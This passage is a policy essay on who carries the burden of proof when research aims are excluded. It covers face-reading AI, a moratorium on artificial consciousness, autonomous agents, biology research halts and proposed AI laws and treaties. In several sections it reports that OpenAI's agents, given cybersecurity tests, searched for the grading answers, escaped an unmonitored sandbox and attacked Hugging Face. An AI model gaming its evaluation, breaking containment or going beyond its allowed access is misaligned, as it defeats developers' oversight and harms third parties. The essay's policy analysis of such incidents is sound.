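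Bowyer and colleagues suggest a fairer test for researchers who reject their argument, using photographs of identical twins, one with a criminal record and one without, and keeping the test images from the developers. So part of the premise is testable. Given how badly earlier attempts have gone, anyone who wants to revive the idea should bear the burden of proof. The publication rule that Bowyer and colleagues propose would roughly impose that burden by rejecting any paper in which each label's images all come from a separate source. This would exclude the flawed experiments but still allow research on the question.

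If the twin test succeeded, many of the letter's signatories would presumably still object, because the police would be treating people as suspects for having faces they can't change. That objection doesn't depend on accuracy, but it is mainly an objection to using the software. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, argue against separating the science from the ethics, because "wrong theories generate wrong interventions". They found a product, marketed to defence contractors, that supposedly detects terrorism and bingo playing. Their argument is strong against such products, but it relies on the theories being wrong, so it can't justify excluding a research aim regardless of the evidence.

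Face reading has continued, and some of the new work is harder to dismiss. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) estimated personality from photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates and found that the estimates predicted pay and career advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. Pay is a meaningful outcome, but the prediction may work partly because employers react to faces. If so, a company that hired on these scores would be automating an existing prejudice. Guenzel and colleagues warn about discrimination as companies increasingly use such tools to screen applicants. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) more modestly predicts only "apparent" personality and disclaims any fixed link between faces and real traits.

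Other critics have sought to restrict use rather than publication. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes a proposal by Stark and Hutson to ban "physiognomic AI" at every level of government in the United States. The EU's AI Act already prohibits some kinds of crime prediction.

### A moratorium on artificial suffering

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The ban would apply even before the research had produced anything to test. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons, and that conscious machines might suffer in enormous numbers. Since there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering, he considers the risk "incalculable" and therefore unethical to take. He also thinks preventing suffering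 matters more than increasing happiness, so the prospect of happy machines does little to change his view.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument is unsound and rests on a category error. According to Nagataki's review of that reply, it objects that Metzinger mixes facts with speculation and that purely conceptual claims can't justify real action. But Metzinger accepts that there may still be no conscious machines in several centuries. His argument requires only that they are possible, so his critics have to show either that they are impossible or that people may ignore such an uncertain risk.

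*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) calls AI consciousness a fallacy. If that is right, the moratorium would protect nobody. But experts are far from agreeing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness requires life, while in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested at least a 25% chance that successors to language models would be conscious within a decade.

Both estimates appear in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025), which takes the danger seriously but rejects the moratorium. Butlin and Lappas worry that companies will create conscious systems by accident while pursuing more capable ones. Their example is Perceiver, an architecture whose designers unintentionally included some elements of a "global workspace", which one leading theory associates with consciousness. Developers could learn from research which features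 to leave out.

Metzinger wants this knowledge too. He proposes four necessary conditions for suffering, including consciousness and a conscious model of oneself, and says that blocking any one of them would prevent it. But he admits that the research needed to solve the problem might create the first artificial suffering. Both sides therefore want to prevent suffering, and much of their dispute is over the factual question of whether careful research would prevent more of it than it caused. Metzinger can't settle that question by calling the risk of research incalculable, because the risk of accidental suffering under a ban is incalculable too.

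The word "knowingly" causes a further problem. A company that never looked for consciousness in its models could say it didn't know of any risk, while a laboratory that checked would lose that excuse. On a stricter reading, anyone who has seen Chalmers's estimate knows of the risk, so the ban might cover most frontier models.

Butlin and Lappas would allow researchers to build a possibly conscious system only if it would contribute significantly to understanding AI consciousness or preventing mistreatment, and only with effective safeguards. Researchers could run only a few copies for a short time, add capabilities gradually and consult outside experts. Researchers usually shouldn't publish the full technical details of a system they believe to be conscious. A company that found it had built one by accident should generally pause the work and not deploy the system.

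These conditions put the burden of proof on the researchers, much as the rules for animal experiments do. But the principles are voluntary, and Butlin and Lappas concede that accurately measuring the costs and benefits is probably impractical. That leaves much to the judgement of the people who want to run the experiment. Metzinger's proposed ban would leave them much less discretion, but no government has adopted it since he presented the idea at the European Parliament in 2017.

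### Fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has an equally categorical title but a different kind of argument. It sorts AI agents into five levels. At the lowest, a model only produces output. At higher levels it chooses which part of a program to run, which tools to use and when to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy affects values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that it increases some benefits but also many risks, and saw "no clear benefit" in giving up human control completely.

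This is a claim about costs and benefits, so evidence can overturn it. Whether the agents of 2026 provide that evidence depends on the definition of full autonomy. If writing and running new code is enough, ordinary coding agents are fully autonomous, and it is hard to argue that they have no clear benefit when developers rely on them for so much of their work. But the paper also defines full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that stays inside a sandbox doesn't meet that definition, and it is much less obvious how users would benefit if it could get out.

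In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Companies have since released agents that can buy things for their users. Wide use shows that people find agents useful, but not that the benefits outweigh the harms, some of which fall on people who never chose to use one. All four of the paper's authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later. The attack is good evidence for their narrower claim, since the agents went well beyond the limits their developers had set.

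Their historical example is weaker support for a general rule. In 1980 computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people found the mistake by comparing different warning systems. This is an excellent reason to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but it has little bearing on an agent that organises meetings.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer people who hope that artificial general intelligence will solve problems such as hunger. They say that if anyone builds it, humans should always keep some control. They defend this position by pointing to the risks, so they would need to reconsider it if those risks proved small. Someone who held it as a moral principle could keep it even if machines turned out to make better decisions.

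### Who decides that an aim is wrong?

The power to exclude an aim as wrong in itself is easy to misuse, because those who hold it don't have to show that anyone would be hurt. In research, much of that power belongs to whoever controls journals and funding. The letter's organisers chose their target with this in mind. Chelsea Barabas, who co-wrote it, said in MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020) that race science keeps emerging "because publishers publish it". The Coalition for Critical Technology's *Who We Are* also blames the systems that fund and promote academics.

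An editor with different morals could use the same power to block work that the signatories value. Datta and colleagues note that 66 countries criminalise same-sex sexual activity. A funder in one of them could call research on gay people's health wrong in itself, and then even evidence that it saved lives would not count in its favour. The case for pluralism offers limited protection here, because Kitcher's version defends unpopular ways of pursuing a goal that everyone shares.

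The signatories could reply that publishing is not neutral either. A respected journal lends credibility to the companies that sell face-reading software, and the people whose faces those companies judge have no part in peer review. This complaint is fair, but it is a better argument for giving those people a say than for a permanent ban.

An exclusion is less likely to entrench one group's views if the people who impose it publish their reasons and say when they will reconsider. Metzinger does both. His moratorium would expire in 2050 unless renewed, and new evidence could end it sooner. Springer kept its reasons secret, so later researchers cannot answer them. The letter's demand that Springer never publish similar studies could have kept out even a twin study that tested the premise fairly and found no support for it.

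## What happened when biologists halted research on suspicion of harm?

Nobody has tried Metzinger's moratorium, but since 1974 biologists and their governments have halted several kinds of research before anyone had shown it was harmful. These cases give some idea of how long such halts last, what ends them and who bears the burden.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1974 they could put frog DNA into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which then copied it. Some of them worried about putting in DNA from a tumour virus. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so such a strain might conceivably spread cancer, though nobody had seen this happen.

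In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked colleagues to postpone some experiments until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". According to Time's *Doomsday*, the halt covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the recombinant DNA technique, also signed the letter and so were delaying their own work.

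Many scientists protested, and nobody had the power to punish those who carried on. Even so, the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That is a strong claim, given that nobody was inspecting laboratories, but the moratorium didn't have to last long. Seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards.

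The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) required researchers to build containment into the design of each experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Physical containment meant equipment such as sealed cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The scientists admitted that their first estimates of risk would be partly guesswork, so they wanted strict standards at the start and looser ones if the dangers proved smaller than feared. Researchers therefore had to show that the containment suited an experiment's estimated risk, but not that the experiment was harmless.

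In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines that set four levels of physical containment and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears in a maximum-containment laboratory by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments.

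The 1974 letter had halted experiments like the mouse experiment. If the halt had been permanent, biologists would have lost some of the best evidence that they could safely relax the rules. NIH is still adjusting the rules. In August 2026, its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement for the guidelines. The replacement would cover all biohazards but remove bureaucratic requirements for low-risk research.

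### The 2014 funding pause

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that, for example, it spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Researchers do this to predict how the pathogen might evolve and to prepare vaccines. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that in 2012 two groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which led flu researchers to adopt a voluntary moratorium on such work. It was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

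The US government went further in October 2014 and stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread through the air. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* says that a series of biosafety incidents at government laboratories prompted the decision. In one, workers may have been exposed to live anthrax. The incidents didn't involve viruses that researchers had made more dangerous, so they provided little evidence about the benefits of the halted experiments. But they were good evidence that even well-equipped laboratories make mistakes, which raises the risk of any experiment with a dangerous virus.

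The government planned to weigh the risks against the benefits and then adopt a new policy. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) gave 2015 as the expected end of this process, but it took until December 2017. According to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), the condition for lifting the pause was a new framework, under which independent experts would assess a proposal's safety, benefits, risks and ethics before the health department considered funding it. Applicants had to persuade the experts that their own project was worth its risks, but nobody had to settle whether this kind of research was worth doing in general.

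The dispute over high-risk virus research remained unsettled when the U.S. lifted its moratorium on funding it. One molecular biologist told Scientific American (*U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*) that he was still not persuaded that the potential benefits outweighed the potential harm. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said the new policy was no great change because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the moratorium. The pause had therefore worked partly as a case-by-case review.

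### The suspensions of 2025

After COVID-19, some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. The dispute increased political pressure for tighter rules. In a May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), President Trump directed agencies to suspend funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy was ready.

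NIH asked its infectious-disease institute for a list of projects that could meet the order's definition. The institute's staff drew up the list, then removed projects they judged not to be dangerous. NIH called the removals inappropriate in a statement that OncoDaily reproduced as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH also said that its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered a temporary pause for the whole list, with a final decision on each project to follow.

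By July 2025 more than 40 grants were on hold, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025). NIH had flagged twelve of these under a clause about giving a pathogen resistance to treatment. The group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, says most of the suspended studies used common methods to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

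NIH's staff and leaders were applying different standards of proof. The staff asked whether a project was dangerous, and the leaders asked only whether it might be. A low standard makes sense for a short pause, because pausing a harmless project for a few weeks costs little, but the standard should rise with the expected length of the pause. Suppose that each month's delay to a harmless project costs 1 unit, that running a dangerous one costs 190, and that a review at the end will tell them apart. A pause of t months is then worthwhile when the probability of danger is above

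t / (t + 190).

The threshold is about 3.6% for a seven-month pause like the one in 1974, and about 17% for a 38-month pause like the one that began in 2014.

The 2025 pause has been long. Reason (2025) reported that September that the order's deadlines for a replacement policy had passed without one. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if the result could also seriously harm society. Research that could "potentially" do so can still receive funding, but the scientists and their institution must first assess its risks and benefits and submit a plan to keep it from becoming dangerous. A single independent panel then reviews the project, within 90 days if practicable.

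Under the policy, research has this potential if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome they think possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. This is a low standard of proof for requiring a review, and the policy doesn't say how high the likelihood has to be. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work could lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

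A Chinese translation of Reardon's article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), includes a further objection from the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who says researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. NIH's current director, Jay Bhattacharya, defends the new panel by arguing that funding agencies should no longer assess the risks of research they fund. He has a point, since an agency that wants a project to succeed may too readily conclude that it is safe.

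The new policy didn't immediately restart the suspended projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described the projects as paused. A tuberculosis researcher with excellent evidence that a project was safe had therefore been unable to restart it for more than a year, because the suspension depended on the government finishing its procedures.

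Nobody has measured the harm from this delay. ASM (2025), a microbiologists' society, said in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostics. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, later told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). These groups represent people who want the grants, but tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so even a small delay to a useful drug could lead to many deaths.

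### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and many of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

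In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes their warning. Their position puts the burden of proof entirely on anyone who wants to make a mirror organism. Some of the 38 had previously been working towards mirror cells.

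No mirror organism exists. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to develop one in 10 to 30 years. The scientists who asked for an exclusion did so before anyone had shown that mirror life was possible or that it would do harm. They inferred the risk from how ordinary immune systems and ecosystems work. Researchers can check parts of that inference without making an organism, for instance by testing how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, which can't reproduce. Unlike a ban on all mirror biology, the exclusion therefore lets researchers gather evidence against it.

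The synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). But some scientists think a ban would be premature, and no government had passed a law against the research as of summer 2026, according to 虎嗅网. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara 2026) reports that some of those who expect mirror organisms to become possible want to ban or heavily restrict the work. The new US policy denies federal money for creating them.

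People can agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium and still disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. Mirror molecules might make useful medicines. A mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) could manufacture them cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Researchers would lose almost nothing today from a ban on the finished organism, since they can't make one yet. If the possible loss were a million times the benefit, the earlier formula would justify that ban if the probability of harm were about one in a million. Researchers would lose much more from a ban on mirror ribosomes, so it would need stronger evidence that these ribosomes make the organism likely.

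### What ended the halts

| Halt | Imposed by | Duration | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists | 7 months | Agreement on containment |
| Airborne bird flu, 2012 | Scientists | About a year | The researchers' own decision, after a public debate about safety |
| Funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | US government | 38 months | A new system of review |
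| Funding for potentially dangerous research, 2025 | US government | Still in force in mid-November 2026 | Agency guidance and a review panel |
| Mirror organisms, 2024 | Scientists, then a US funding ban | Still in force | For the scientists, compelling evidence of safety |

All three completed halts ended when enough people accepted the rules for doing the research, not because anyone had shown that it was harmless. With recombinant DNA, the most useful evidence came after the work restarted, and it led NIH to relax the rules. Anyone who promises to lift a halt "when the evidence is in" should therefore say who will collect that evidence and whether the halt allows them to.

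As far as anyone knows, scientists observed both of the completed voluntary halts. These halts were fairly short, and the scientists who imposed them were giving up their own research time, so they had a reason not to prolong them. Officials who suspend other people's grants lose much less from a delay. That may help explain why the government's halts have lasted longer, though governments also have more people to consult.

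The halts probably did little harm to recombinant DNA research, and later experience suggests that most of the feared dangers were small. The 1974 letter was still defensible, because a seven-month delay was reasonable when nobody could estimate the risk, and the letter helped produce the rules under which researchers learned more. The gain-of-function halts are much harder to judge, because nobody can observe a pandemic that they prevented or a vaccine that they kept researchers from developing.

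### Which conditions carry over to AI?

For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace investigated whether scientists really had foreseen a danger and acted to reduce it, and what their experience might teach people about AI. The institute, known as MIRI, works on the risks of advanced AI. Grace interviewed Berg and David Baltimore, another of the letter's signatories.

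Matching containment to risk carries over fairly well to early AI experiments, where the closest equivalent to a weakened bacterium is a small model too weak to do much damage. But results from small models may not hold for frontier models, which are also much harder to contain. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, and OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test in July 2026.

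The US policy on pathogens separates designing an organism from making one. It allows purely computational research, even if the result is a design for a new biological agent, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of denying it funds. Someone who has a design for a virus still needs a laboratory to make it. The gap between research and use is much smaller in AI, because the file that training produces is already a working model.

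The number of people who would have to agree to a halt depends on what it covers. In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and a letter in a leading journal could reach most of them. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so an agreement not to use a method at that scale would need about as few parties. An agreement not to study the method at all would need thousands of people with a few chips each, and nobody could check whether they complied.

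Commercial pressure is the biggest difference between the two fields. When Berg's group published its letter, no company was selling products made with recombinant DNA, and most of the researchers depended on public grants. The seven-month halt delayed their work and perhaps prevented a few discoveries. An AI company that stopped for seven months could fall a model generation behind its rivals. Withholding federal grants wouldn't stop such a company, because its money comes from investors and customers. Even in biology, the government would need new legislation to stop dangerous research at every US organisation, according to the 2026 policy.

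Biologists in 1974 disagreed about how dangerous their experiments were, but a short halt worked because enough of them thought it was reasonable. AI experts are more divided over training on a model's internals. They agree more about architectures with very many loops, which worry even some people who weren't worried about Astra.

Very deep loops in frontier models are therefore the AI method most like mirror life. No company is known to have released such a model, so a limit would be less disruptive now than after several companies had built products around one. But a mirror bacterium is either alive or not, whereas a developer can add loops one at a time and save a little money with each. Mirror bacteria also offer few benefits that mirror molecules can't provide more safely. A company asked to give up deep loops would ask what it would get in return and whether its competitors had stopped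 too.

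## Who carries the burden under AI laws and proposed bans?

Unlike a voluntary halt, a law can bind every competitor at once. Lawmakers must decide who has to prove what, and when. They can require proof when researchers start an experiment, when a company trains a large model or uses it internally, or only when the company sells the model.

### Europe's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI mostly as a product. Article 2 exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university that wants to train a small model against a dishonesty probe, or run its layers a hundred times, therefore does not have to prove anything under the Act.

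Among other practices, Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed extending the bans to tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

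Legislators had to justify each ban only once. To enforce a ban, an authority has to show that a company's product fits the description, but usually not that the product has hurt anyone. The ban on manipulative techniques is an exception, since it applies only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A company can't escape a ban on emotion detectors by proving that its detector is accurate. Because the bans mainly cover selling and using such software, researchers can still test whether it works.

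The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs). The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but extra duties apply unless it persuades the European Commission. These include assessing and reducing risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use, so the research exemption protects a frontier company less than it protects a university.

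### An accident before release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a kind of testing that product rules tend not to cover. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) explains that the models were given a set of cybersecurity challenges, but instead of solving them, they looked online for answers and for clues about how OpenAI was grading them. The sandbox should have kept them off the open internet, but nobody was monitoring them, and they had enough time and computing power to keep trying until they got out.

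A regulator enforcing a rule about release would have had nothing to inspect, because no customer had the models. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientifically based research protocols. A protocol might require someone to watch the agents and stop the run if they start probing the sandbox. Researchers would have to show before an experiment that their precautions suit it, much as biologists did after Asilomar.

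Protocols like that could well have prevented the July attack, but MacCarthy and Beier admit that a sufficiently powerful model might escape from the best sandbox anyone can now build. A company could instead avoid dangerous experiments until control improves, but they doubt that one would do this alone, since it might permanently lose ground to a rival that carried on.

The attack is strong evidence that developers should have duties during testing, but much weaker evidence for excluding any particular research direction, because better containment and monitoring might have stopped the agents whatever their architecture.

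### What the United States has agreed to, and what it might

The White House's main agreement with AI companies is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerns AI in general despite its name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and a board committee makes sure that any problems get fixed.

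The accord does cover development, and the companies promise to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. But each company proves its case to an auditor it has chosen and to its own directors. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

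An earlier voluntary framework came out of a White House meeting in August, but the government has kept its rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Developers without access to the rules can't know what they would have to show.

By early December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what happens before a model is blocked:

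- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to do the testing and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent testers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before a company used them even internally, and the models would have to meet standards set by the government.

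The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the three that could clearly exclude a research direction. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company that persuaded the evaluators could still have to pay if the evaluators were wrong. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

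### When the government has to persuade a judge

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a very different burden of proof. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This account relies on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's report on the leaked draft.

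The Commerce Department would have to take its case to a federal court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

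Calvin's objection matters a great deal in Kaplan's formula. If a judge gave no weight to the harm of leaving a dangerous model available, A would be zero and the threshold for blocking the model would be a probability of 1, which no evidence could exceed. Judges would presumably consider why Congress passed the law, but the draft still favors the developer in the comparison.

One argument for involving a judge is that an official who can block a model on suspicion can also use that power to punish a company the government dislikes, and a court makes the official give reasons. But Hashim points out that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, and would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them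 to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", but after the criticism Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state law.

Suppose evaluators spend a month on a new model and can't tell whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer would probably have to wait under the MONITOR Act, because it needs approval, but the model would go on sale under Anthropic's draft, because an inconclusive result doesn't show an imminent risk. An architecture that hides a model's reasoning would be just as hard to block under Anthropic's draft, because poor monitorability makes a danger harder to find but isn't one of the three dangers the draft lists.

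### Banning the research itself

Most of these American proposals regulate models, but Article VIII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, restricts research. It applies to research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) or make the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions cover much better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips.

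A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify each restricted activity as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would have to make controlled research available to the division for review, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The article exempts work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

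The division could redraw these lines as conditions change or when researchers ask it to. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could move a line immediately, so one official could exclude a research direction on suspicion. To last longer than 30 days, the change would need approval from an Executive Council on which the United States and China would each have a veto.

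Article VIII sets no standard of evidence for the division to prohibit something, or for a researcher to have a prohibition lifted. The presumption would favour the existing rules, because either power could also block a relaxation, even if a researcher had excellent evidence for it.

The boundary is also unclear. The article restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed for superintelligence, but according to its notes, the aim is to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Muon, an optimizer that made training up to about 1.4 times as fast, would probably be legal under the first wording and illegal under the second.

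Another article of the treaty more directly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a new method. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to consent in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal except for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, but Article VIII would still apply to them, so a student could break the treaty with an experiment too small for anyone to inspect.

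### Two conditions for superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people have signed it. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be developed safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in."

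The first condition puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, and it sets a high standard. Convincing most experts might not be enough, since a large minority could still prevent a broad consensus. Evidence of safety wouldn't satisfy the second condition, because the public could accept that a system was perfectly controllable and still refuse to let a few companies own it. This seems right for a technology that would affect everyone, but it means no experiment could by itself lift the prohibition.

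The statement doesn't say who would decide whether the conditions had been met. The draft treaty is somewhat more specific about what might end its restrictions. It suggests a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project.

| Rule | Stage | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
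|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Sale or use | An authority must show that the product fits a listed ban | The product stays available |
| EU AI Act, models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Development, sale and use | The developer must show that its model is an exception | The extra duties apply |
| White House Accord | Training and deployment | The company must satisfy its auditor and its board | The company decides |
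| FRONTIER Act | Mainly release | The government must find the model dangerous | Release probably goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | The developer must win approval | The model waits |
| SAFE AI draft | Before internal or external use | The developer must meet government standards | It depends on the standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | The government must convince a judge of an imminent, listed risk | The model stays available |
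| Draft treaty, Article VIII | Research | The Research Controls division classifies the work, with no stated standard | The existing line stays |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development | Supporters of building it must win over scientists and the public | The prohibition stays |

### How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies control much of the access that researchers need to study those risks. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s both used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI regulations to produce evidence. They set out 15 goals for such regulations, including registering models,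 reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having independent experts assess risks.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) put more weight on grounding policy in scientific understanding and systematic analysis instead of hype. But they also think policy should speed up the production of evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose their safety practices and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

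Someone who accepts either paper can support a law that makes companies report accidents in testing, because such a law costs little if the danger turns out to be small and helps show whether it is. The papers disagree about what to do with expensive restrictions until the size of the danger is known. An indefinite ban on a research direction needs far more support than a reporting rule, and under the cost comparison set out earlier, even Casper and colleagues' argument wouldn't justify every ban proposed on suspicion.

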